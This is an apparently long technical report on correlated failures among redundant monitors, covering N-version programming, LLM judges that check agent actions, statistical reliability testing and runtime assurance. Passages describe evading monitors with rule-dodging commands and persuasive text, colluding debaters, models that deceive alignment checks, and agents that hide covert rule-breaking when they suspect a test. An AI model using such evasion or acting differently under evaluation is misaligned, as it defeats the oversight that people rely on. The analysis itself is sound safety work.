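Of the 27 programs, six never failed on any of the million cases, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99 per cent. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. With independent failures, the chance of eight programs failing on even one of the million cases would have been only about 1 in 5,000, even if each program had failed on 1 per cent of cases.

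The experiment can be criticized because students wrote the programs, most of whom had worked in computing for only a few months, and because the reference program might also have contained a fault. Knight and Leveson argued that a fault common to the reference and all the other programs would only have hidden more shared failures. They also asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest and got surprisingly similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

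Researchers have also disagreed about what the result means for practice, though their positions are compatible. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming must be used with care and that any estimate of its reliability must allow for dependent errors. Les Hatton later argued that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated. In the example above, adding a second monitor of the same kind cuts the misses from 100 to 20, which is a large improvement, but a safety calculation that assumed 10 would be wrong by a factor of two.

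### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs, using the original specification. Twenty-three language models, running in five coding tools, each wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests.

Of the 48 programs, 27 made no errors in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using a different language or tool often did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 written with different tools.

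Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two conditions in the specification. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. If three points lie almost in a line, the smallest circle around them has the outer two at opposite ends of a diameter and the third inside. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Other failures came from an ambiguous passage about angles.

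Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three programs, using majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the method is useful.

The averages overstate how much voting would help a typical program, because one very poor version failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Any two sound versions can outvote the poor version. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times, close to the 429 cases on which programs failed together.

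The experiment used only one specification, and each combination of model, tool and language produced only one program. The models may also have learned from overlapping training data, which could explain some of their shared mistakes, although the students in the 1980s made shared mistakes without it.

### Rules and language-model judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint misses among monitors that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a monitor should block.

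One monitor was a set of 174 rules from AgentTrust, a system Yang developed. Each rule was a pattern to look for in the text of the action. The other four monitors were LLM judges, three of them models from Anthropic's Claude family and one recorded as GPT-5.5. The judges saw the proposed action, the tool and its settings, but not the written description of each test case, because the description often revealed the threat.

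The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the actions that should have been blocked (see table). Of the three Claude judges, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 per cent and Sonnet missed 17.0 per cent.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |
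| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |

Opus missed 59 actions. Haiku missed 29 of those 59, nearly half, but only about a tenth of the whole set. The rules missed 7 of the 59 (12 per cent), close to their overall rate. Seven is a small number, so the true rate at which the rules and Opus both miss an action could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent.

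The last column converts each joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁ × p₂). Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of cases count as two layers if both miss the same 1 per cent, and as 1.3 layers if both miss the same 5 per cent. If both miss the same 10 per cent, they count as one layer, because the second catches nothing that the first missed.

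The measure describes how far misses overlap, not how useful a monitor is. When the two miss rates differ, even complete overlap gives a value above 1, because the two monitors cannot both miss more cases than the better one misses alone. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86 per cent of the actions. Paired with each judge, the list scored 1.91 to 1.97. Complete overlap would have given 1.83 to 1.88, so these scores are weak evidence of independence even though they look close to it.

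Yang measured what one more monitor adds to each of the four possible groups of three judges by counting the missed actions it would have caught. Summed over the four groups, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, with actions referred to a human counted as not stopped. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. The improved rules still caught only 86, because other monitors had already caught what the new rules found. A monitor's improved score when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to its value alongside others.

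### How far these results reach

The rules did well partly because they suited the test. Three hundred of the actions came from the set the developers had used to tune the rules. The project team wrote another 630 later, but when one of those exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the action in the set. The rules missed about 6 per cent of the actions that should have been blocked in each of these two sets. The remaining 189 actions involved subjects the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and databases, and there the rules missed 46 of the 87 that should have been blocked, or 52.9 per cent. If a monitor misses half of the actions it should block, adding it to a judge can at best halve the number that get through, even if its misses are independent of the judge's.

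Yang also ran the monitors on 558 risky commands from another team's collection, and every monitor missed most of them. On this set, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was only about halfway between independence and complete overlap, though two judges' misses still overlapped much more with each other.

The test cases included no attempts to get past the monitors, so the measured joint miss rate does not measure how often both would fail against someone looking for actions that they both miss. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and add text meant to persuade the judge.

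Even without an attacker, Yang could not establish that the rules and judges were independent. The criterion was that a miss by the rules change the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met it, mostly because there were too few misses to tell. The data showed no detectable link between the rules' misses and the judges', which is a weaker finding than independence.

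Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral to a human counted as a catch or as a failure to stop the action. In each case, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that often made them. The GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so it missed 1.4 per cent if referrals count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they count as failures. For a real system, the right choice depends on whether somebody reads the referrals and acts before the harm is done.

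In 50 of 112 batches, the provider also used a different version of the Opus judge from the one Yang had requested, and in most of those the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. A version change can greatly affect results. In the main test, the newer Sonnet missed 95 actions and flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones. In a repeat run, an older version missed only 21 but flagged 76 harmless ones. The repeat run differed in other ways, so the version may not explain the whole gap. In both runs, the judges' misses overlapped far more with each other than with those of the rules.

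### Why language models make the same mistakes

In Yang's study, a judge from another company overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with each other. Yang tested this judge, a DeepSeek model, on two of the three sets.

Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work Yang cites, also found that when two models from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If errors keep becoming more alike, two excellent judges would each miss fewer cases than two mediocre ones, but a larger share of the cases they missed could be the same.

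The monitors may miss the same cases because they share training data or because those cases are hard, and the two causes are difficult to separate. Yang estimated how hard each action was from how many of the other monitors missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on which monitors the estimate included and how it counted referrals. The rest may reflect shared training or difficulty that the estimate did not capture.

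Yang also describes a study by Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot break its rules. An attacker adapted to the defences during the test. The 15 pairs of defences that could be compared scored from 0.30 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 means no association between their failures and 1 means identical failures. Once the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, almost all the association disappeared.

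The joint miss rate includes shared misses whatever their cause, so the cause matters for choosing a remedy but not for estimating how many hazards get through. If two judges miss an action because they learned from the same data, a model with different training may catch it. If the text of the action does not reveal the danger, no reader of that text will catch it, and the monitor needs other information, such as what the command would do in a test environment.

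### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

The same problem affects alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Developers often plan to combine several in the hope that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always fail under the same conditions.

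One study compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a model that pretends to be aligned during training, and tasks whose results are about as hard to judge as to produce.

Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into current practice, but they have almost the same weaknesses. All three are vulnerable to at least five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is pretending but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal states, so it does not depend on debaters, but a model that learned to deceive early may fool it. Both are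 vulnerable to a model that behaves well in training and then generalises dangerously.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument, not experiment, and call them exploratory. Some are unsettled within the paper. For example, Dung and Mai warn that AI systems trained by iterated amplification, in which a person splits a task among weaker AIs, might deceive or collude, but their summary table lists neither as a weakness. They give no probabilities, so their comparison cannot be used to estimate how often two techniques would fail together. It resembles the list of shared causes that starts a dependent-failure analysis.

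They deliberately excluded monitoring, but some of the conditions would affect it too. An LLM judge is useful only if it can recognise a harmful action that a capable agent has chosen. On tasks where judging is as hard as acting, training on ratings could produce a badly behaved agent, and the judge monitoring that agent could miss the bad behaviour.

### Which differences help

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of ways to make programs differ, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They calculated how much majority voting improved reliability, as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

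| What the versions had in common | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| At least two different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| At least two different styles | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped, which suggests that one model with two sets of instructions should not be counted as two monitors. The gain also depended on which models were paired. With five versions, one pair of weak models did worse than the average of its individual programs, while a well-matched pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69 per cent of the possible gain.

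Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98 per cent of the problems for which its program passed a basic check, compared with 97 per cent for the strongest pair. The study did not include the largest models available. Voting also differs from monitoring, because a weak model can help outvote a strong one, but a monitor that can only block actions cannot override another monitor's block.

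Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two monitors with the same weakness could likewise miss different cases in a small test and still fail together on new ones.

Yang's comparison of fixed rules with language models is the best evidence for a larger difference, but it holds only where the rules cover the hazard. Ghanem makes a similar case for other conventional tools, such as programs that detect memory errors and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification, which do not learn from the data that shaped the model. Their usual weakness is that they cover only some hazards. For example, a memory checker will not flag a program that sends a customer list to the wrong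 person if the program has no memory errors.

Monitors that use different methods will still miss the same cases if they all check against the same mistaken requirement, such as a policy document that doesn't list customer emails as confidential.

Human reviewers may miss different cases from an automated judge, but the way they work can remove that difference. Ghanem describes a study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the judge's verdict first may adopt its reasoning and its mistake. Ghanem also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own judgement before seeing it. A developer could therefore hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. For the reviewer to catch what the judge misses, the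 developer must also send them some of the actions the judge approved.

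## Showing reliability by testing and operating experience

A second monitor built separately may still miss what the first one misses, so someone has to measure how often a monitor, or a group of monitors, lets harm through. The direct way is to present hazards and count how many get past. A reliable monitor seldom fails, so a successful test campaign usually ends with no failures, and the strength of the evidence then depends on how many hazards the monitor stopped.

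### How many demands are enough

If a monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is *p*, it handles one demand with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a monitor only just too unreliable to accept would probably fail at least once. For 95 per cent confidence, such a monitor should pass all *n* tests no more than 5 per cent of the time:

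(1 − PFD)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

Taking logarithms and rounding up gives the number of demands:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − PFD)

| PFD to show | Confidence | Calculation | Demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 95% | −2.9957 ÷ −0.0100503 | 299 |
| 10⁻³ | 99% | −4.6052 ÷ −0.0010005 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | −2.9957 ÷ −0.000100005 | 29,956 |

To demonstrate a small probability of failure on demand (PFD), a monitor must pass about 3 ÷ PFD tests without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, or 4.6 ÷ PFD for 99 per cent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives this rule for each safety integrity level. Demonstrating a PFD ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many tests. Yang's test set contained 560 actions that a monitor should block, so even a perfect score could only have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the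 PFD was below about 0.5 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure means that a monitor with a PFD of exactly 1 in 100 would pass about one such campaign in 20. The probability that a particular monitor meets the target also depends on how likely it was to meet the target before testing.

If two different monitors each pass 300 tests, and either one can stop a hazard, the tests support a PFD of about 1 in 100 for each monitor. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, calculate what such tests support for the pair without assuming that the monitors fail independently. In the worst case, both monitors fail on exactly the same demands and the numbers of tests add up, so the 600 tests support a joint PFD of 1 in 200. Multiplying the two PFDs would give 1 in 10,000, but that assumes independence.

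### After a failure

One failure in 299 demands raises the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the PFD from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. A campaign that allows for one failure needs 473 demands to show a PFD of 1 in 100. For the other two targets in the table, the number of demands rises to about 6,640 and 47,400.

Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before they begin. If they plan 299 tests but extend the campaign to 473 whenever they see a single failure, a monitor with a PFD of exactly 1 in 100 will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

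If engineers repair the monitor after a failure, its earlier successes are evidence about a different version. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the practice for nuclear protection systems as correcting the software and restarting the testing from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is prudent because a repair may achieve nothing or introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software.

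An inadequate monitor can pass by chance when testing starts again after each repair. If none of the repairs helps, a monitor with a PFD of 1 in 100 has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each new campaign, and about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten. An assessor should therefore ask how many campaigns came before the successful one.

### What the assessor believed beforehand

A Bayesian calculation starts from the assessor's beliefs about the PFD, called the prior, and updates them with the test results. One simple family of priors has a single number *b*, which works as though the assessor had already seen *b* − 1 successful demands. After *n* more successes:

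probability that the PFD is at most *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵇ

An assessor who considers every PFD from 0 to 1 equally likely has *b* = 1 and needs 298 successes to be 95 per cent sure of a PFD below 1 in 100, one fewer than in the first calculation. An assessor with *b* = 200 is 87 per cent sure before any testing and needs only 99. A sceptic who considers higher PFDs more likely, in proportion to their size, needs 471. After 300 successes, the first two would be at least 95 per cent sure, but the sceptic would not.

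The prior matters more as the target becomes stricter. Littlewood and Strigini consider software that runs continuously and has not failed for some period. An observer who began with no opinion should give even odds that it will run without failure for another period of the same length, so a thousand hours without failure supports an even chance of another thousand. To expect a million hours after a thousand-hour test, the observer essentially must have expected them before the test.

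A prior belief that the monitor's software is reliable needs its own evidence. One possible source is the track record of the method used to build the software. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no earlier opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes, that probability is 6 in 7, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a million hours. A mathematical proof about the monitor's software could justify a stronger prior belief.

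### Why quiet years prove little

The formula depends on the number of demands, and a monitor for a rare hazard gets very few. Bishop and Povyakalo's version gives the highest probability of failure on demand (PFD) compatible with n successful demands in a row, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 per cent confidence.

| Demands handled without a failure | Upper limit on the PFD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
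| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A tank's trip that has to act once every ten years would take 2,990 years to meet 299 demands. A company with 1,000 such tanks could record that many in about three years, if the trips, their maintenance and the hazards were alike at every site. Twenty years without a demand on a single tank is good evidence about the gauge and the people who watch it, but not about whether the trip would work, because it was never called on to act.

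An agent that attempts 100 hazardous actions a year produces 299 demands on the monitor in about three years. But if the operator learns of hazardous actions only when the monitor flags them, the operator's records will leave out any it missed, and the monitor will appear to have caught every one.

Testers therefore have to create demands, either by simulating hazards or by planting them in real work. Unlike a proof test, these tests vary the hazard, so they can also reveal kinds of hazard that the monitor misses. Their results apply to real operation only to the extent that the created hazards resemble real ones.

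### Conditions for using the formula

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508 sets for this kind of testing. The main ones are that test demands have the same distribution as demands in use, that the tests are independent, and that the testers can detect every failure.

Matching the distribution means finding out which events can place a demand on the monitor, how often each occurs and what the monitor's sensors would register. In a nuclear plant, these events include a loss of coolant, a failed pump and a faulty control rod, and each affects temperature, pressure and coolant flow differently.

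Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new applications have identical input distributions, since a small difference can matter greatly. For example, some software stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, years of faultless operation will not have revealed the problem. They also describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

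Failure-free hours on other customers' sites support a reliability claim only if the new site will present the same inputs in the same proportions. This condition rules out many claims from operating experience, even if a supplier can point to 100 million such hours. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could show that the condition holds for a complex operating system.

Monitors that learn from examples pose a further problem, because a tiny change to an input can change their answer. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines estimates of how often each region of possible inputs will come up in use with estimates of how often the component gives wrong answers close to examples it has handled correctly. The paper described testing of learned components against realistic use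 as still at an early stage.

Tests that repeat one another are not independent. Suppose testers write 30 hazardous tasks for an agent, each in ten wordings. If the monitor always treats the ten versions alike, the 300 tests count as only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score shows a PFD of at most 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Memory can also make tests dependent. A reactor's protection system normally resets after each trip, so every test starts from the same state, but when an LLM judge reads a long transcript, earlier actions can affect its next decision.

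Testers also need a dependable way to tell success from failure, which software engineers call an oracle. This is fairly easy for a reactor, since every simulated accident should cause a trip, but for an agent somebody has to decide whether each action was hazardous. If the testers overlook half of the monitor's failures, 299 apparent successes show a PFD of about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

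### Where statistical testing has worked

The computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through this kind of testing before the station entered service. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the final version was tested with 5,000 simulated demands to support a PFD of 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence, for which the formula requires 4,603.

*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a similar exercise. The monitor was a digital system that must trip when conditions in an experimental loop of a test reactor in Idaho become dangerous. The researchers chose accident sequences from the reactor's risk analysis and used a physical model to calculate the pressures, temperatures and flows that each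 would produce. An automated rig then fed these values to the system as signals and recorded whether and when it tripped.

In 10,000 test cases, Chu and colleagues found no fault in the system's logic and no hardware failure. They could not reproduce one apparent failure, which they traced to the test equipment. By the formula, 10,000 successes support a PFD of 3.0×10⁻⁴ at 95 per cent confidence. Counting the apparent failure would raise that by more than half, to 4.7×10⁻⁴, so the result depends on their judgement about the test equipment. Some trips also came early or late, probably because the modules that convert the signals were slightly inaccurate.

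Tests of this kind can find faults as well as count them. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes a monitor that EDF Energy uses at its nuclear stations to detect sudden changes in strain. It should raise an alarm when the strain changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In more than 3,000 randomised tests, it missed some changes just beyond that limit because an undocumented feature rounded its time window down to a multiple of five seconds. Engineers changed the settings to allow for this, and a new set of tests produced no failures.

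That monitor passed its signal to a separate alarm unit, and EDF had no facility for running thousands of tests on the two together, so it tested each device separately against a stricter target. Another EDF test campaign, on motor protection relays, showed a PFD below 10⁻² and cost roughly £50,000 to £70,000.

Statistical testing can also find faults that other methods miss. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports that its researchers applied the method to turret-control software that had already been through standard tests. They found every fault the standard tests had found, and some new ones. The university was presenting the benefits of its own research, so it had reason to choose a favourable example. The same source also quotes EDF's 2017 plan to run 50,000 tests on the protection system for the new Hinkley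 Point C station, enough to support a PFD of 10⁻⁴ at 99 per cent confidence.

These monitors suited the method unusually well because they do one job, they return to a known state, and engineers can calculate what their sensors would register in an accident.

### How far testing can go

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

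Finding and repairing faults does not shorten the required testing time enough to make it practical. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in six other programs to the one-in-a-billion target. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

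Monitors that seldom have to act are easier to test because testers can skip the wait between decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at the same target, a system that makes one decision a month would fail after an average of only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They thought this estimate was optimistic because slow systems usually do more work per decision, and checking each answer also takes time.

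Faster computers have since made very long simulated campaigns possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then matter more than the number of tests. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a simulator leaves out the hazards a monitor misses, then without other evidence, a billion successful runs cannot make an assessor much more than 95 per cent sure of the monitor.

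They also reject the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Some requirements are still far beyond it. They cite the PFD of 10⁻⁹ required for the protection system of a proposed British reactor. Showing this at 99 per cent confidence would take 4.6 billion successful tests, or nearly 9,000 years at one test a minute.

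### A better driver and a less safe car

All these calculations assume that the demands stay the same, but changing the primary system changes the demands. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested the effect of such changes in a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate monitor, with its own laser sensor and conventional software, used the distance and relative speed of objects ahead to calculate whether the car had to brake.

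The researchers saved five versions of the driver at successive stages of training and left the monitor unchanged. Each version drove 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. Each trip first ran without the monitor until the driver crashed or reached the destination. The researchers then replayed the trip with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This showed which crashes the monitor prevented, and the monitor had no opportunity to cause one by braking needlessly.

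Without the monitor, the second and fifth versions were the safest drivers. The table shows how the results changed from the second to the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes the monitor failed to prevent | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
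| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The extra training made the driver safer at every level of traffic but made the car as a whole, with driver and monitor combined, less safe. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the driver crashed 26 per cent less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both had it. The monitor still made every version safer, and the fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first with it.

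Some loss of effectiveness is natural if training removes the hazards that a monitor handles well, because a larger share of the remaining hazards will be difficult even though the car is no worse. That cannot explain the whole result, because unprevented crashes per kilometre also rose. The later driver must have got into situations where this monitor could not prevent a crash, and done so more often than the earlier driver.

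Using the monitor's PFD measured with the second version to predict the fifth version's crash rate gives 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39 per cent too low.

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any real car, and the results come from a single course of training. Terrosi and colleagues show that such reversals can happen but do not claim that they are common. A safety case therefore cannot simply assume that a better primary system makes the whole safer.

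### A PFD belongs to a pair

A monitor's PFD is an average over the kinds of hazard that the primary system produces:

PFD = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …

Here *qᵢ* is the share of demands that are of kind *i*, and *mᵢ* is the monitor's miss rate for that kind. The shares depend on the primary system and its surroundings, so only the miss rates describe the monitor.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 hazardous actions a year, 90 crude and 10 subtle, and its monitor misses 2 per cent of the crude ones and half of the subtle ones. The PFD is 6.8 per cent, and about seven actions a year get through. A new model then replaces the agent's old one and attempts 40 hazardous actions a year, 20 of each kind. With the same monitor, the PFD rises to 26 per cent and about ten actions a year get through, even though the agent attempts fewer than half as many as before.

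A PFD measured with one model therefore does not apply to the next. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the primary system and the monitor together after every change to the learned component, which they acknowledge is much more work than assessing the two separately. Recording results by kind of hazard could reduce that work, since developers could keep the old miss rate for each kind and measure only each kind's share of the new model's hazards. But this is safe only if the new model's subtle actions are no harder to recognise than the old model's, which developers would have to check with fresh examples.

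### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a valve, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because the text it reads can reveal that the situation is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to estimate how likely each was to be a test. In a random pair of one test and one real example, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group scored 92.

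If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, this can affect a monitor's test results. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Raising their awareness of this reduced covert actions, and lowering it increased them.

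If an agent behaves better in tests than in use, the condition that test demands match those in use no longer holds. If the new agent in the example above avoided subtle misbehaviour whenever it suspected a test, its monitor would have a PFD of 2 per cent in testing and 26 per cent in use. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 2 per cent figure without correcting it.

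An LLM judge could also be affected if obvious signs of a test make it more suspicious than it would be of ordinary work. The test would then underestimate the miss rate for each kind of hazard, as well as having the wrong mix of hazards.

Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work, or by planting hazards among an agent's ordinary tasks and intercepting its actions before they do damage. They can also ask a model to pick out the planted cases. If it does no better than chance, recognition is less likely to have distorted the result, although a different model might still notice something the first one missed.

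## Showing reliability by keeping the monitor simple enough to verify

Testing seldom supports a PFD much below 1 in 10,000, and testers have to start again when the primary system changes. If a monitor is simple enough, engineers can instead try to show that its design contains no faults. Their strongest tool is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification in every case, including untested ones.

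Such proofs take a lot of work. seL4, a verified operating system core, has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof is about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years, according to *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues. The software in a self-driving car is far larger, and nobody can write down exactly what all of it should do. Engineers can leave that software unproved and concentrate on verifying a small monitor that can take control away from it.

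### Switching while the fallback can still work

The Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998, pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simple, carefully built one that only has to keep the system safe. Chow and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

The designer defines the safe states, such as those in which a car has not hit anything. The recovery region is the smaller set of safe states from which the plain controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor has to switch to the plain controller before the system leaves this region, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. If it switches later, the plain controller may be unable to prevent harm.

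Suppose a car is travelling at *v* metres per second towards a stationary obstacle *d* metres ahead, and the fallback is to brake at a constant rate *b*. Once the brakes grip, the car needs v² ÷ 2b metres to stop, so the recovery region is:

d ≥ v² ÷ 2b

At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. A monitor that switched at exactly 40 metres from the obstacle would be too late, because brakes take time to respond. If they take 0.4 seconds, the car travels 8 metres before it starts to slow and hits the obstacle at almost 9 metres per second, or 20 miles per hour.

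The monitor also checks the distance only at intervals, and the driving system may be speeding up in the meantime. Let τ be the time between checks plus the brakes' delay, and *a* the car's greatest acceleration. Before the brakes grip, the car could reach a speed of v + aτ and travel vτ + aτ² ÷ 2 metres. The monitor may therefore leave the driving system in control only if:

d ≥ vτ + aτ² ÷ 2 + (v + aτ)² ÷ 2b

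With a check every 0.1 seconds, τ is 0.5 seconds. If the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it could travel 10.25 metres before the brakes grip and would then need 44.1 metres to stop from 21 metres per second. The monitor must brake if the distance is below about 54.4 metres.

If this rule holds now, the monitor can safely wait until the next check, because the car will still have room to stop if the rule fails then. If the rule holds when the car sets off, the car will never hit the obstacle, whatever the driving system does. The argument does not depend on how often the driving system makes mistakes, so it remains valid after an upgrade that would invalidate a measured PFD.

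It does depend on the physical figures. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, a car following the same rule could hit the obstacle at 13 metres per second, about 30 miles per hour. A threshold of 83.8 metres would prevent this, but the monitor would then often brake unnecessarily on a dry road.

### Runtime assurance for aircraft

The standards organisation ASTM (2021) applies this approach to aircraft in its standard F3269, under the name runtime assurance. The standard's examples include a system that avoids collisions with the ground and an autopilot that uses machine learning. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the design from a draft of the current edition. A safety monitor watches the complex function, or the behaviour of the aircraft, and a switch gives control to a recovery function when necessary. An input manager checks unverified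 data before the other parts use them. The monitor, switch, recovery function and input manager all need the assurance level that the complex function's job demands.

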